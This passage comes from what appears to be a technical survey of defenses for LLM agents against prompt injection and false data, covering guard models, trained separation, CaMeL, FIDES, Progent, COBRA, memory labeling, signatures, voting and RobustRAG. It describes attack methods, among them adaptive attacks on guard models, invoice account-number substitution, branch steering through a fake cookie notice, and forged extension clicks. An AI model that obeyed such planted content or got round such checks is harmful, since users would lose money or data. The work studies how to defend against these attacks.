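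On AgentDojo, CoDeL reduced the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%, compared with 9.7% when training used a fixed set of attacks. CoDeL also raised the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 63.2% to 77.9%. Task completion matters because an agent can have a low attack success rate and still be useless. With TSGuard on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, only 3.4% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed none of the users' tasks while under attack.

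Yang and colleagues tested CoDeL on two small models, and only against attacks in tool results. Emails, web text and retrieved documents reach the office assistant as tool results, and trained separation is most likely to hold for these channels. Trained separation can backfire for the contractor's messages, which arrive under the "user" label, and for notes in the system message. Tool descriptions are also a weak point, as GPT-5's results on MCP Security Bench showed.

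### Attackers who know the defense

Researchers have usually tested defenses on attacks written before the defense existed. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to improve the attack, while tests of defenses relied mainly on handwritten templates. The number of attempts counted can also affect the results. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured success rates of 0% to 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn. Rates that low make it very hard to tell a good defense from a poor one.

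In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defenses used prompting, training or filtering, and the team designed attacks specifically for each one. The claimed attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

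Three guard models let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Two other defenses relied on information hidden from the attacker, but attackers who modeled how the defense worked succeeded up to 95% of the time.

These rates are for well-prepared attackers. The attacks on guard models used the guards' confidence scores as feedback, and someone who emails an office assistant wouldn't normally see those scores. But an attacker can download a public guard model and practice on it, so a defender who uses one should assume that attackers have tested their messages against it.

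Later trained defenses have done better against adaptive tests, though they still do worse on these than on fixed tests. Yang and colleagues used two test suites, AutoDojo and ASPI, that adapt their injections to the defense.

| Defense | AutoDojo | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeL | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| PIGuard | About 42% | 29.9% |

CoDeL's rates are two to three times its 4.2% rate on AgentDojo. They are far below 90%, but the two studies gave their attackers different methods and resources, so the difference may not be due to better defenses.

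Laboratories respond to such results by combining training with monitoring around the model. Their newest models resist more attacks, as GPT-6 Astra did in the Gray Swan tests, but those tests used a curated set of attacks, so an attacker who had studied the safeguards might do better. Monitoring alone also has limits, since repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded more than half the time even with safeguards on.

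Rahman and Kim found a larger difference between a finished product, ChatGPT, and a model they accessed directly, GPT-4o. ChatGPT resisted their reworded attacks in all 48 valid trials, while GPT-4o had leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials with some of the same attacks. They couldn't tell why; ChatGPT may have used another model, a filter on web pages or stricter instructions. The ChatGPT trials checked only whether it revealed the secret in its reply, not whether an attacker could make it use a connected tool.

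### Why false data gets through

Suppose the printing firm really does change banks and emails its new account number. A thief could send the same email with a different number. A guard model that examines only the text has no basis for treating the two emails differently. If honest and false messages have the same distribution of wording, then

*P(flag | false) = P(flag | honest)*.

The guard model therefore can't increase the share of false emails it blocks without increasing the share of honest ones it blocks by the same amount. Some thieves write clumsily or use a strange address, and a guard model may notice those mistakes, but a more careful thief can avoid them.

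The results fit this explanation. Text detectors in *WAInjectBench* caught between 0% and 8.3% of attacks that contained no explicit instructions, and GhostWriter's memory attacks mostly escaped detection when they were worded as facts or polite requests. A plain false account number contains even less for a detector to find.

The other methods don't address the problem either. A marker correctly labels the account number as outside data, but the employee has asked the assistant to use that data. A paraphrase has to preserve the number, because changing it would corrupt honest invoices. Trained separation teaches the model to use the data it receives for the user's task and to ignore any instructions in that data. Paying the thief's account is consistent with that training. Checking the number against the supplier record might show that it is wrong, but none of the four methods does this.

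## Choosing defenses that limit what incoming data can cause

A defender can also assume some attacks will deceive the model and restrict what a deceived model can do. Ordinary software outside the model checks each action before the harness carries it out. For example, the office assistant's harness could block any payment whose destination came from an email, however harmless the email looks.

### Least privilege and integrity

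Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An assistant summarizing emails doesn't need the payment tool, so the harness can withhold it for that task. A login alone doesn't enforce least privilege, because a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026).

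Paying an invoice requires both the mailbox and the payment tool, so withholding tools doesn't help. Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model addresses this kind of case by assigning an integrity level to each program and piece of data, and prohibiting low-integrity data from influencing anything at a higher level. Under the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. A looser version lets a program read lower-integrity data, but the program's level then drops to match, so an assistant could read a stranger's email but could not make a payment afterwards.

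Information-flow control applies the same idea by labeling data and restricting which actions the labeled data may influence. With two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, anything derived from the values *x* and *y* gets the label

*ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)*,

where ⊔ gives U if either label is U. The label depends only on where the data came from, so the software never has to judge the content.

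This rule is very restrictive for a language model, which reads its whole context before each step. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterward counts as untrusted too. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) added labels and rules to an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o. Even without an attack, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

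### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this problem by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. It has not seen any outside data at this point.
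2. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables. The privileged model never sees what is in them.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or document, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model can read the text and return an answer, but it has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps a label on every value, and a value derived from untrusted text stays untrusted.
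5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the rules for that tool.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection in this design. The fixed program provides control-flow integrity, which means untrusted data can't add actions or change their order. The labels and rules protect the data flow, meaning the values the program passes to its tools. Without these labels and rules, the quarantined model can still give wrong answers that suit an attacker.

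Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL achieves near-zero attack success with high utility on the AgentDojo benchmark. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defenses of this kind, including CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, reduce task completion by up to 30% on the same benchmark.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to recover some of that lost usefulness. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if the result would lower the label of the planner's context, so the planner can read trusted results normally.

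The planner may also open a variable, but doing so makes the planner's context untrusted and removes its access to restricted tools. A safer option is to have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the hidden text. If the only possible answers are yes and no, an attacker can influence that one bit but can't insert text into the planner's context.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, pairing each with every attack goal in the same environment. An ordinary agent carried out the attacker's goal in 152 cases, compared with 21 for FIDES without its rules and none with them. These counts exclude cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, including three for the full version of FIDES. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

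| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES usually did better than an ordinary agent under the same rules, but much worse than one without rules. A stronger planner helps. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with a weaker model, because o1 was better at working with variables. Both models are old, so current ones may lose less performance under the rules.

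The security result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues got them by marking a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labeling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### Following one invoice through the labels

Suppose an employee tells the assistant to "pay the invoice in my inbox". The privileged model in a CaMeL-style agent might write this program:

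```
email   = find_email("latest invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("amount and account number", email)
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

If the email contains an order to make a second payment, the order has no effect, because the program contains only one payment and the quarantined model that reads the order can't make another. But a thief who changes the account number in the email can redirect the payment, because the program copies that number into it.

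| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to make one payment | The employee's request | T |
| The email | The mailbox | U |
| The amount | The quarantined model, which read the email | U |
| The account number | The quarantined model, which read the email | U |

A rule that checks only whether the decision to pay was trusted would allow this payment. The defender also needs a rule for the recipient. Costa and colleagues give a similar one for messages, where the recipient must be trusted but the text need not be. For payments, the condition is

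*ℓ(decision) ⊔ ℓ(account) = T*.

Here the left side is T ⊔ U, which equals U, so the harness stops the payment and asks the employee. Costa and colleagues say the rules in their AgentDojo tests did not check tool arguments. Those rules would probably have allowed the changed account number, so the result of "no successful attacks" doesn't cover this case.

Kolluri and colleagues describe two ways to ask the employee for approval. The employee can approve the single call, such as a payment of 480.00 to a particular account, or endorse the email, which changes its label to T and lets the planner read it without losing any permissions. Endorsement saves effort when an email lists ten tasks, because the employee answers once instead of ten times. For the invoice, it saves no effort and is riskier, because any instruction planted in the email would also become trusted.

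In either case, the employee can't learn from the rule whether the account number is right. An honest invoice gets the same labels and triggers the same request, so the employee will approve many genuine payments before a fraudulent one arrives. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmations lead to fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by up to a factor of 1.9 by giving the planner the rules so it could avoid breaking them. But they counted approvals on harmless tasks and assumed the user would say yes, so their results don't show how often people would notice a thief's account number.

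COBRA, a defense from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), prompts the user earlier, while the agent is still planning. The user must provide any critical value that neither the request nor an authorized source supplies. The employee then has to find the account number instead of agreeing to one on the screen. This protects better unless the employee copies the number from the same email.

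### Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts tool calls without labeling data, using rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow messages only to a colleague named Alice. The harness blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because an attacker could manipulate those proposals, a separate program checks them. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current policy allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

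*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, this applied to 6% of the proposed changes.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful on both. In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

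Progent could narrow its policy without preventing the invoice fraud. Suppose the first policy allows one payment to any account. After the agent reads the email, the policy model could restrict payment to the account number in the email. Because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, it takes effect without approval, even though the only account it permits belongs to the thief. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

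### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

A developer can also design an agent so that some attacks are impossible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
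|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
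| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted data without tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before any outside data arrives, as in CaMeL | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimization | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

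A customer service chatbot that only sends people to the right settings page can use an action selector and lose little usefulness. The office assistant needs one of the patterns with a separate plan, but those patterns leave the account number exposed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten example applications but didn't measure how often attacks succeeded or how much usefulness was lost.

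Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

The office assistant has all three when it pays an invoice, so the rule again calls for an approval request. The rule is most useful for splitting up jobs that don't need to share a session. For instance, the assistant could research suppliers on the web in a session with no access to the mailbox or bank account. Meta reports no measurements and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover less severe results of an injection, such as misinformation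 in the agent's answer.

### Why these defenses should carry over

A guard model has to recognize an attack, so it can miss one that uses new wording or an image instead of text. A rule that no value labeled untrusted may determine the payee doesn't depend on the attack's wording, form or entry point. Label-based rules are therefore likely to carry over between entry points, provided the harness attaches the right label at each one.

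Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA, which applies one set of rules to both actions on web pages and calls through MCP, the standard for connecting tools. In 72 attack cases, the attacker's operation moved from one channel to the other. All 72 attacks succeeded when the channels did not share rules, and none succeeded when they did.

Progent also worked in a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Shi and colleagues applied a single policy to the whole system, which was possible because all the agents worked for the same user.

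The condition about labels is harder to meet at some entry points than others. Costa and colleagues assume that system messages, user messages and tool descriptions are trusted. In the office assistant, the notes are in the system message, the contractor's agent writes under the "user" label, and outside suppliers write some of the tool descriptions. If a developer installed FIDES without changing this assumption, it would treat data from three of the assistant's seven entry points as trusted.

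The developer can relabel the notes and the contractor's messages. Descriptions are harder to handle because the planner has to read them. COBRA partly addresses this by stopping if a description changes after the user has approved it. This check reduced the number of successful attacks that altered an approved description from 4 of 5 to none.

### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

A fixed plan works only if the agent can know the necessary steps before it reads anything. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. If *D* is the set of possible states of the mailbox, files and other data, and *S(d)* is the set of action sequences that complete the task in state *d*, then the task is data independent if

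*⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅*, taken over all *d* in *D*,

so at least one sequence works in every state. Paying a named bill meets this condition, since the agent always reads the file and then sends the money. "Do what today's to-do list says" doesn't, because a different list needs different actions.

AgentDojo contains few tasks of the second kind. Li and colleagues count 6 of 97, although Costa and colleagues' classification implies about 20. Li and colleagues therefore built AgentDyn, with 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks that take 7.1 steps on average. In each task, the agent encounters at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table shows how often agents completed the tasks without an attack, and how often attacks succeeded in 560 test cases. DRIFT, a defense, starts from a plan but can approve departures from it.

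| Defense | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack here but completed no tasks. Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of the attacks against it succeeded. For open-ended work, the weaker protection may therefore be more practical.

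The test put defenses that rely on approval at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Without that instruction, the agents kept stopping. The zero for CaMeL may also partly reflect how they set it up. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by what the user's request leaves open, and finds that 12 leave open which action to take, 30 leave open only a detail, and 18 specify everything. By that count, a fixed plan should have been possible for some of them. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, which is itself a drawback.

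Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey and tests. Defenses that restricted what the agent could do sometimes refused so early that the agent couldn't finish complex tasks, and they cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

### Clicks and shell commands

Rules about tool calls work best when the call shows what will happen. A call named "pay" with an account and an amount is easy to check. An agent that operates a screen mostly clicks at coordinates, and the same click could open a tab or confirm a transfer.

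Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to screen agents. Since the planner has no access to the screen, it writes a plan with a branch for every situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks.

The design reportedly retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one attempt per task, the figure was 28.4%. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and a FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

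The branches also give attackers a new target. In branch steering, the attacker adds no new action but makes the agent take a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan said to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Checks against the page's source code and checks by a second vision model did not reliably stop such attacks. Both have to interpret the page, so their success, like that of guard models, depends on the form of the attack.

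COBRA instead checks the requests that a click makes the browser send. It compares each request's destination with what the current branch allows. If it has an approved description of the site's operations, it also checks the operation and the values sent. In 74 attack cases, branch steering and related attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain two-model agent. None of 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the two-model agent's performance on harmless tasks.

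This is a strong result, but it has two limits. Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the rules in force at that moment, so the figures leave out harm that the rules allow. COBRA also checks only web requests and tool calls, so it would miss a click that deletes a file on the user's own computer without sending a request.

A shell, the text interface through which coding agents run commands, presents a similar problem. It can read and delete files, install software and send data anywhere, so permission to use it is permission to do almost anything. A rule that matches the text of a command doesn't examine the contents of any script the command starts. The COBRA approach suggests placing the check later, for instance by running the shell in a sandbox that can reach only approved files and addresses.

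### Labels that get lost

Labels protect an action only if they are still attached when the agent uses the data. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that FIDES doesn't keep its labels when the agent writes a summary to memory. Because the agent wrote the summary, a later session may treat it as trusted even if every fact in it came from a stranger's email.

The simplest remedy is to label everything from a session as untrusted if the session read anything untrusted. Das and colleagues used this in the defense that stopped their email-theft attacks, and it works with any type of memory because the harness keeps the labels. *AgentKernel* (2026) rejects it as impractical, since one web excerpt would make most of a session's memory unusable. It labels individual memories instead, and acknowledges that this will miss some untrusted ones if it misidentifies a memory's source.

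MemLineage estimates how strongly each earlier entry influenced a new one. If the influence is above a threshold, the new entry inherits the untrusted label. The threshold is hard to set because repeated rewriting weakens the estimate. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scenarios, the estimate for the *K*th rewrite is

*w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K − 1)*,

which falls from 0.9 to about 0.22 by the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first rewrite and miss the fifth, while a very low one would mark many harmless memories as untrusted. MemLineage stopped all six attacks in a small AgentDojo test, but the researchers had deliberately made the agent vulnerable, and most of their other tests ran without a live model.

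*PerMIT* (2026) keeps untrusted memories out of the planner's context and gives it only references to them. Before a tool can receive the text of an untrusted memory, the user must see the exact text and accept it for that tool. In the paper's example of an attack planted in one session and triggered in the next, the outcome depends entirely on whether the user accepts the text.

Labels are also lost when data passes between organizations. The contractor's agent may have a label showing that an account number came from an email, but the A2A protocol doesn't pass that label on. Ouyang and Hou classify messages from agents outside the defender's control as external, along with web pages. If the assistant treated them this way, the contractor's agent could still propose a repair date, but it couldn't choose where the deposit goes without someone's approval.

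### False data in an allowed field

Rules have to leave some fields open to untrusted data, or the agent couldn't use what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can put any text in the message. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when an assistant summarizes three emails and sends the summary to someone. An instruction in one of the emails could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter rule could require the text to be trusted as well, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone else a summary of strangers' emails.

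The temperature sensor leaves the defender with the same choice. If the harness forbids untrusted data from affecting the cooling, the assistant can't respond when the server room really overheats. If the defender makes an exception for the sensor, false readings can affect the cooling just as true ones can. The harness can still limit the damage by letting the assistant increase the cooling on its own but not switch it off. To limit the damage further, the harness would need other evidence of the actual temperature.

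## Choosing defenses that establish who sent the data and whether it is true

A second thermometer could provide other evidence of the temperature. The harness would then need to check that each reading comes from a thermometer, that nobody changed it on the way, and that it is correct. These are separate checks, and most defenses perform only one or two of them.

| Question | What can answer it | What can still be wrong |
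|---|---|---|
| Did the data arrive unaltered? | A signature | The sender may have sent something false |
| Who produced it? | A signature, plus a provenance record if the data passed through several hands | The real source may be dishonest or mistaken |
| Is it correct? | A comparison with independent evidence | The other evidence may share the same fault |

### Signatures and provenance records

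When a sender signs a message with its private key, the harness can check the signature with the matching public key. A successful check proves only that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. The public key on file must also belong to the right sender, since a thief who replaces the printing firm's public key with his own can sign as the firm. Signatures on old messages stay valid, so an attacker could resend this morning's normal temperature reading while the servers overheat. If the thermometer includes the time in the text it signs, the harness can reject old readings.

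A valid signature doesn't make the content true or safe. A website can sign a page that includes a visitor's comment, and the signature is valid even if the comment contains a planted instruction.

A provenance record covers the data's history as well as its last sender. For the account number that the contractor's agent sent, it might have three entries:

1. The contractor's mail server received an email from a certain address.
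2. The contractor's agent copied an account number from that email.
3. The agent sent the number to the office assistant.

Each party signs its own entry together with a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can change an entry later without being detected. But a dishonest agent can leave out the email and write that the number came from the accounts department, and its signature then proves only that the agent made this claim.

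An accurate record of where data came from is still useful because label-based rules depend on it, and after a fraud it helps the defender find everything else that came from the same email. Origin can also provide weak evidence that data is correct. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on document retrieval, describes RAGRank, a method that considers a source's authority when ranking documents. This should help against an unknown website, but not against a thief who writes from a supplier's real email account.

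### A browser assistant that didn't check who clicked

In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which can read a user's email, documents and calendar. Certain clicks on Anthropic's website start one of nine built-in tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extension didn't check whether the user had made the click. Another extension with access to that website could therefore forge a click and start a task that reads the user's Gmail.

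By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic in May, and The Hacker News found it still present in the version released on July 7. The extension left beta in August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

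After an earlier flaw, Anthropic limited outside requests to the nine tasks. This stopped other extensions from giving Claude arbitrary instructions, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that it didn't restrict who could make a request. A guard model would have had nothing to flag, because the forged click started a task that Anthropic had worded itself. A better model wouldn't have helped either, since the flaw was in the Claude for Chrome extension.

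Checking where a command came from can also fail if an attacker controls the source. In September, researchers at Forever Security showed that one browser extension could take over AI features in five products, including Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant accepts commands from one trusted web page, and the extension could change that page. The assistant identified the page correctly but could not verify that the user had given the command.

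These were demonstrations, and they worked only if the victim had installed the attacker's extension. Google and Microsoft had fixed their products by early July. But Gal Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) describes a related flaw in Claude Dispatch, which lets people send work from a browser to an agent on their computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, though Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design.

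### Comparing several readings

To check whether a reading is correct, the harness needs something to compare it with. Suppose the server room has three thermometers. Two correctly read 19.9 and 20.1 degrees, and an attacker controls the third. The harness could combine the readings by taking their mean or their median, which is the middle value when they are in order.

| Third reading | Mean | Median |
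|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 35.0 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| 350.0 | 130.0 | 20.1 |

An attacker who falsifies one of three readings can move the mean as far as they like, but the median stays within the range of the other two.

In general, a median of *2f + 1* readings tolerates *f* bad ones. At least *f + 1* readings are then honest, while only *f* readings come before the median in order and *f* come after it. The honest readings therefore can't all lie on one side of the median, which gives

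*lowest honest reading ≤ median ≤ highest honest reading*.

Taking the median protects against one bad reading from three thermometers, or two from five. This protection fails if an attacker controls two of the three. For example, if the third thermometer correctly reads 20.0 and the attacker's two report 35.0 and 35.2, the median is 35.0.

The median can also discard a correct and important reading. If one rack of servers overheats, the thermometer beside it may read 35 degrees while the others read 20. The harness should therefore calculate the median and also report any large disagreement to a person.

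Taking the median doesn't work for account numbers, because the middle of three numbers may belong to a stranger. The harness can instead require several independent sources to give exactly the same number. If at most *f* of *2f + 1* sources are bad and the rest are correct, a majority will always give the true number.

### When agents have to agree with one another

The median works when one program receives every reading. If several agents have to agree by exchanging messages, a dishonest agent can send each of the others a different message. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analyzed this situation in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), and engineers now call a participant that can behave in any way "Byzantine".

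Suppose agent A tells agents B and C whether to turn off the cooling. B receives "turn it off" from A, but C reports that A said "leave it on". Either A gave conflicting orders or C misreported A's order, and B can't tell which. A fourth agent would give B another report, so B could follow the majority. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that agreement through unsigned messages needs at least *3f + 1* members to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones.

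| Bad members (*f*) | Readings needed for a median | Members needed for agreement by unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

They also showed that signatures nobody can forge remove the *3f + 1* limit. If A signs its orders, C can't invent one, and two conflicting orders with A's signature prove that A is dishonest. But if A is honest and passes on a false temperature, the other honest agents will still all agree on it.

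*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents. Those guarantees assume that members behave deterministically, that others can verify their behavior, and that the number of bad members is known. But a language model's output varies, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and an attack that spreads between agents can increase the number of bad members during a task.

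The conclusion may be too strong as a claim about the counting argument itself, which allows a bad member to behave in any way. The bound would still hold if we counted every agent that makes a mistake as bad. In practice, though, nobody can say in advance how many agents that will be.

### Copies and shared weaknesses

Both bounds assume that no more than *f* sources are bad, which is hard to guarantee if one attack can affect several sources. Ten web pages that copied an account number from the same press release count as one source. Three thermometers that write to one log don't protect against someone who can edit the log. An employee who checks an invoice by calling the number printed on it may reach the thief, so the call is independent evidence only if the number came from somewhere else.

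Even a check that compares many measurements can fail. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that coordinated false measurements can pass a power grid's consistency check, because they fit together as true ones would. This research, like the proofs about medians and Byzantine agreement, predates language-model agents. Defenders against false sensor readings have to rely on this older literature, since the experiments on language models below use documents and questions.

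Agents that run on the same model may fail on the same input. Suppose each of three agents has a 10% chance of accepting a false account number, and the assistant pays if at least two accept it. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong payment is

*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028*,

or 2.8%. If the same messages fool all three, it stays at 10%, and the two extra agents add cost without adding protection.

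Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they had different makers and architectures.

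A newer comparison of 38 models supports choosing voters by how they behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' written answers shared. They then gave the models ten separate benchmarks and scored how often each pair made the same error, correcting for chance. The score fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most shared structure to 0.086 among those with the least. Choosing pairs whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 versus 0.139).

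Both studies measured ordinary mistakes. An attacker who looks for a message that fools several models at once could cause more shared failures than the studies found.

### Answers that tolerate a few poisoned documents

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), applies majority reasoning to document retrieval. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one context, where a malicious passage can affect how the model reads the others. RobustRAG prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately.

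In one version, software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. The model then writes the final answer using only the keywords that appear in enough answers. If eight answers about the highest mountain contain "Everest" and one contains "Fuji", only "Everest" remains. A malicious passage can add at most one to any keyword's count.

This limit lets the researchers calculate every final answer an attacker could cause. They certify a question if all of these answers are correct. The certification holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, so it avoids the main weakness of tests with a fixed set of attacks.

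The table shows results for the keyword version, with ten passages per question and 100 questions per row. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system always answers correctly when one passage is malicious.

| Model and question set | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
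| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |

RobustRAG hardly changed accuracy when there was no attack. Certified accuracy is much lower because it measures performance against the worst possible passage. Against actual attacks on the RealtimeQA questions, accuracy stayed at 72% for Mistral and 64% for Llama.

RobustRAG also worked about equally well against planted instructions and false data. The next table shows how often one malicious passage produced the attacker's answer on RealtimeQA.

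| Attack | Mistral 7B: ordinary → RobustRAG | Llama 2 7B: ordinary → RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 66% → 15% | 97% → 12% |
| False statements | 80% → 15% | 76% → 11% |

A guard model would probably have done much worse on the false statements. RobustRAG doesn't need to recognize either kind of attack, because it limits how much any one passage can contribute. The protection weakens as the number of malicious passages grows, and certified accuracy reaches zero when half the passages are malicious. The system also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer. These models date from 2023, but the reasoning about the number of malicious passages doesn't depend on the model.

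The office assistant would benefit less, because RobustRAG needs several honest passages that contain the answer, and the printing firm's new account number might appear in only one document. If the document store also holds five old invoices, a vote would reject a thief's account number, but it would also reject the firm's real new one. Xiang and colleagues tested single-fact questions and short biographies, so their results don't show how the method would work for an agent that takes actions.

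### Using rank and similarity

RobustRAG gives every passage an equal vote. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also takes into account the search engine's ranking of the documents. It answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It then keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents.

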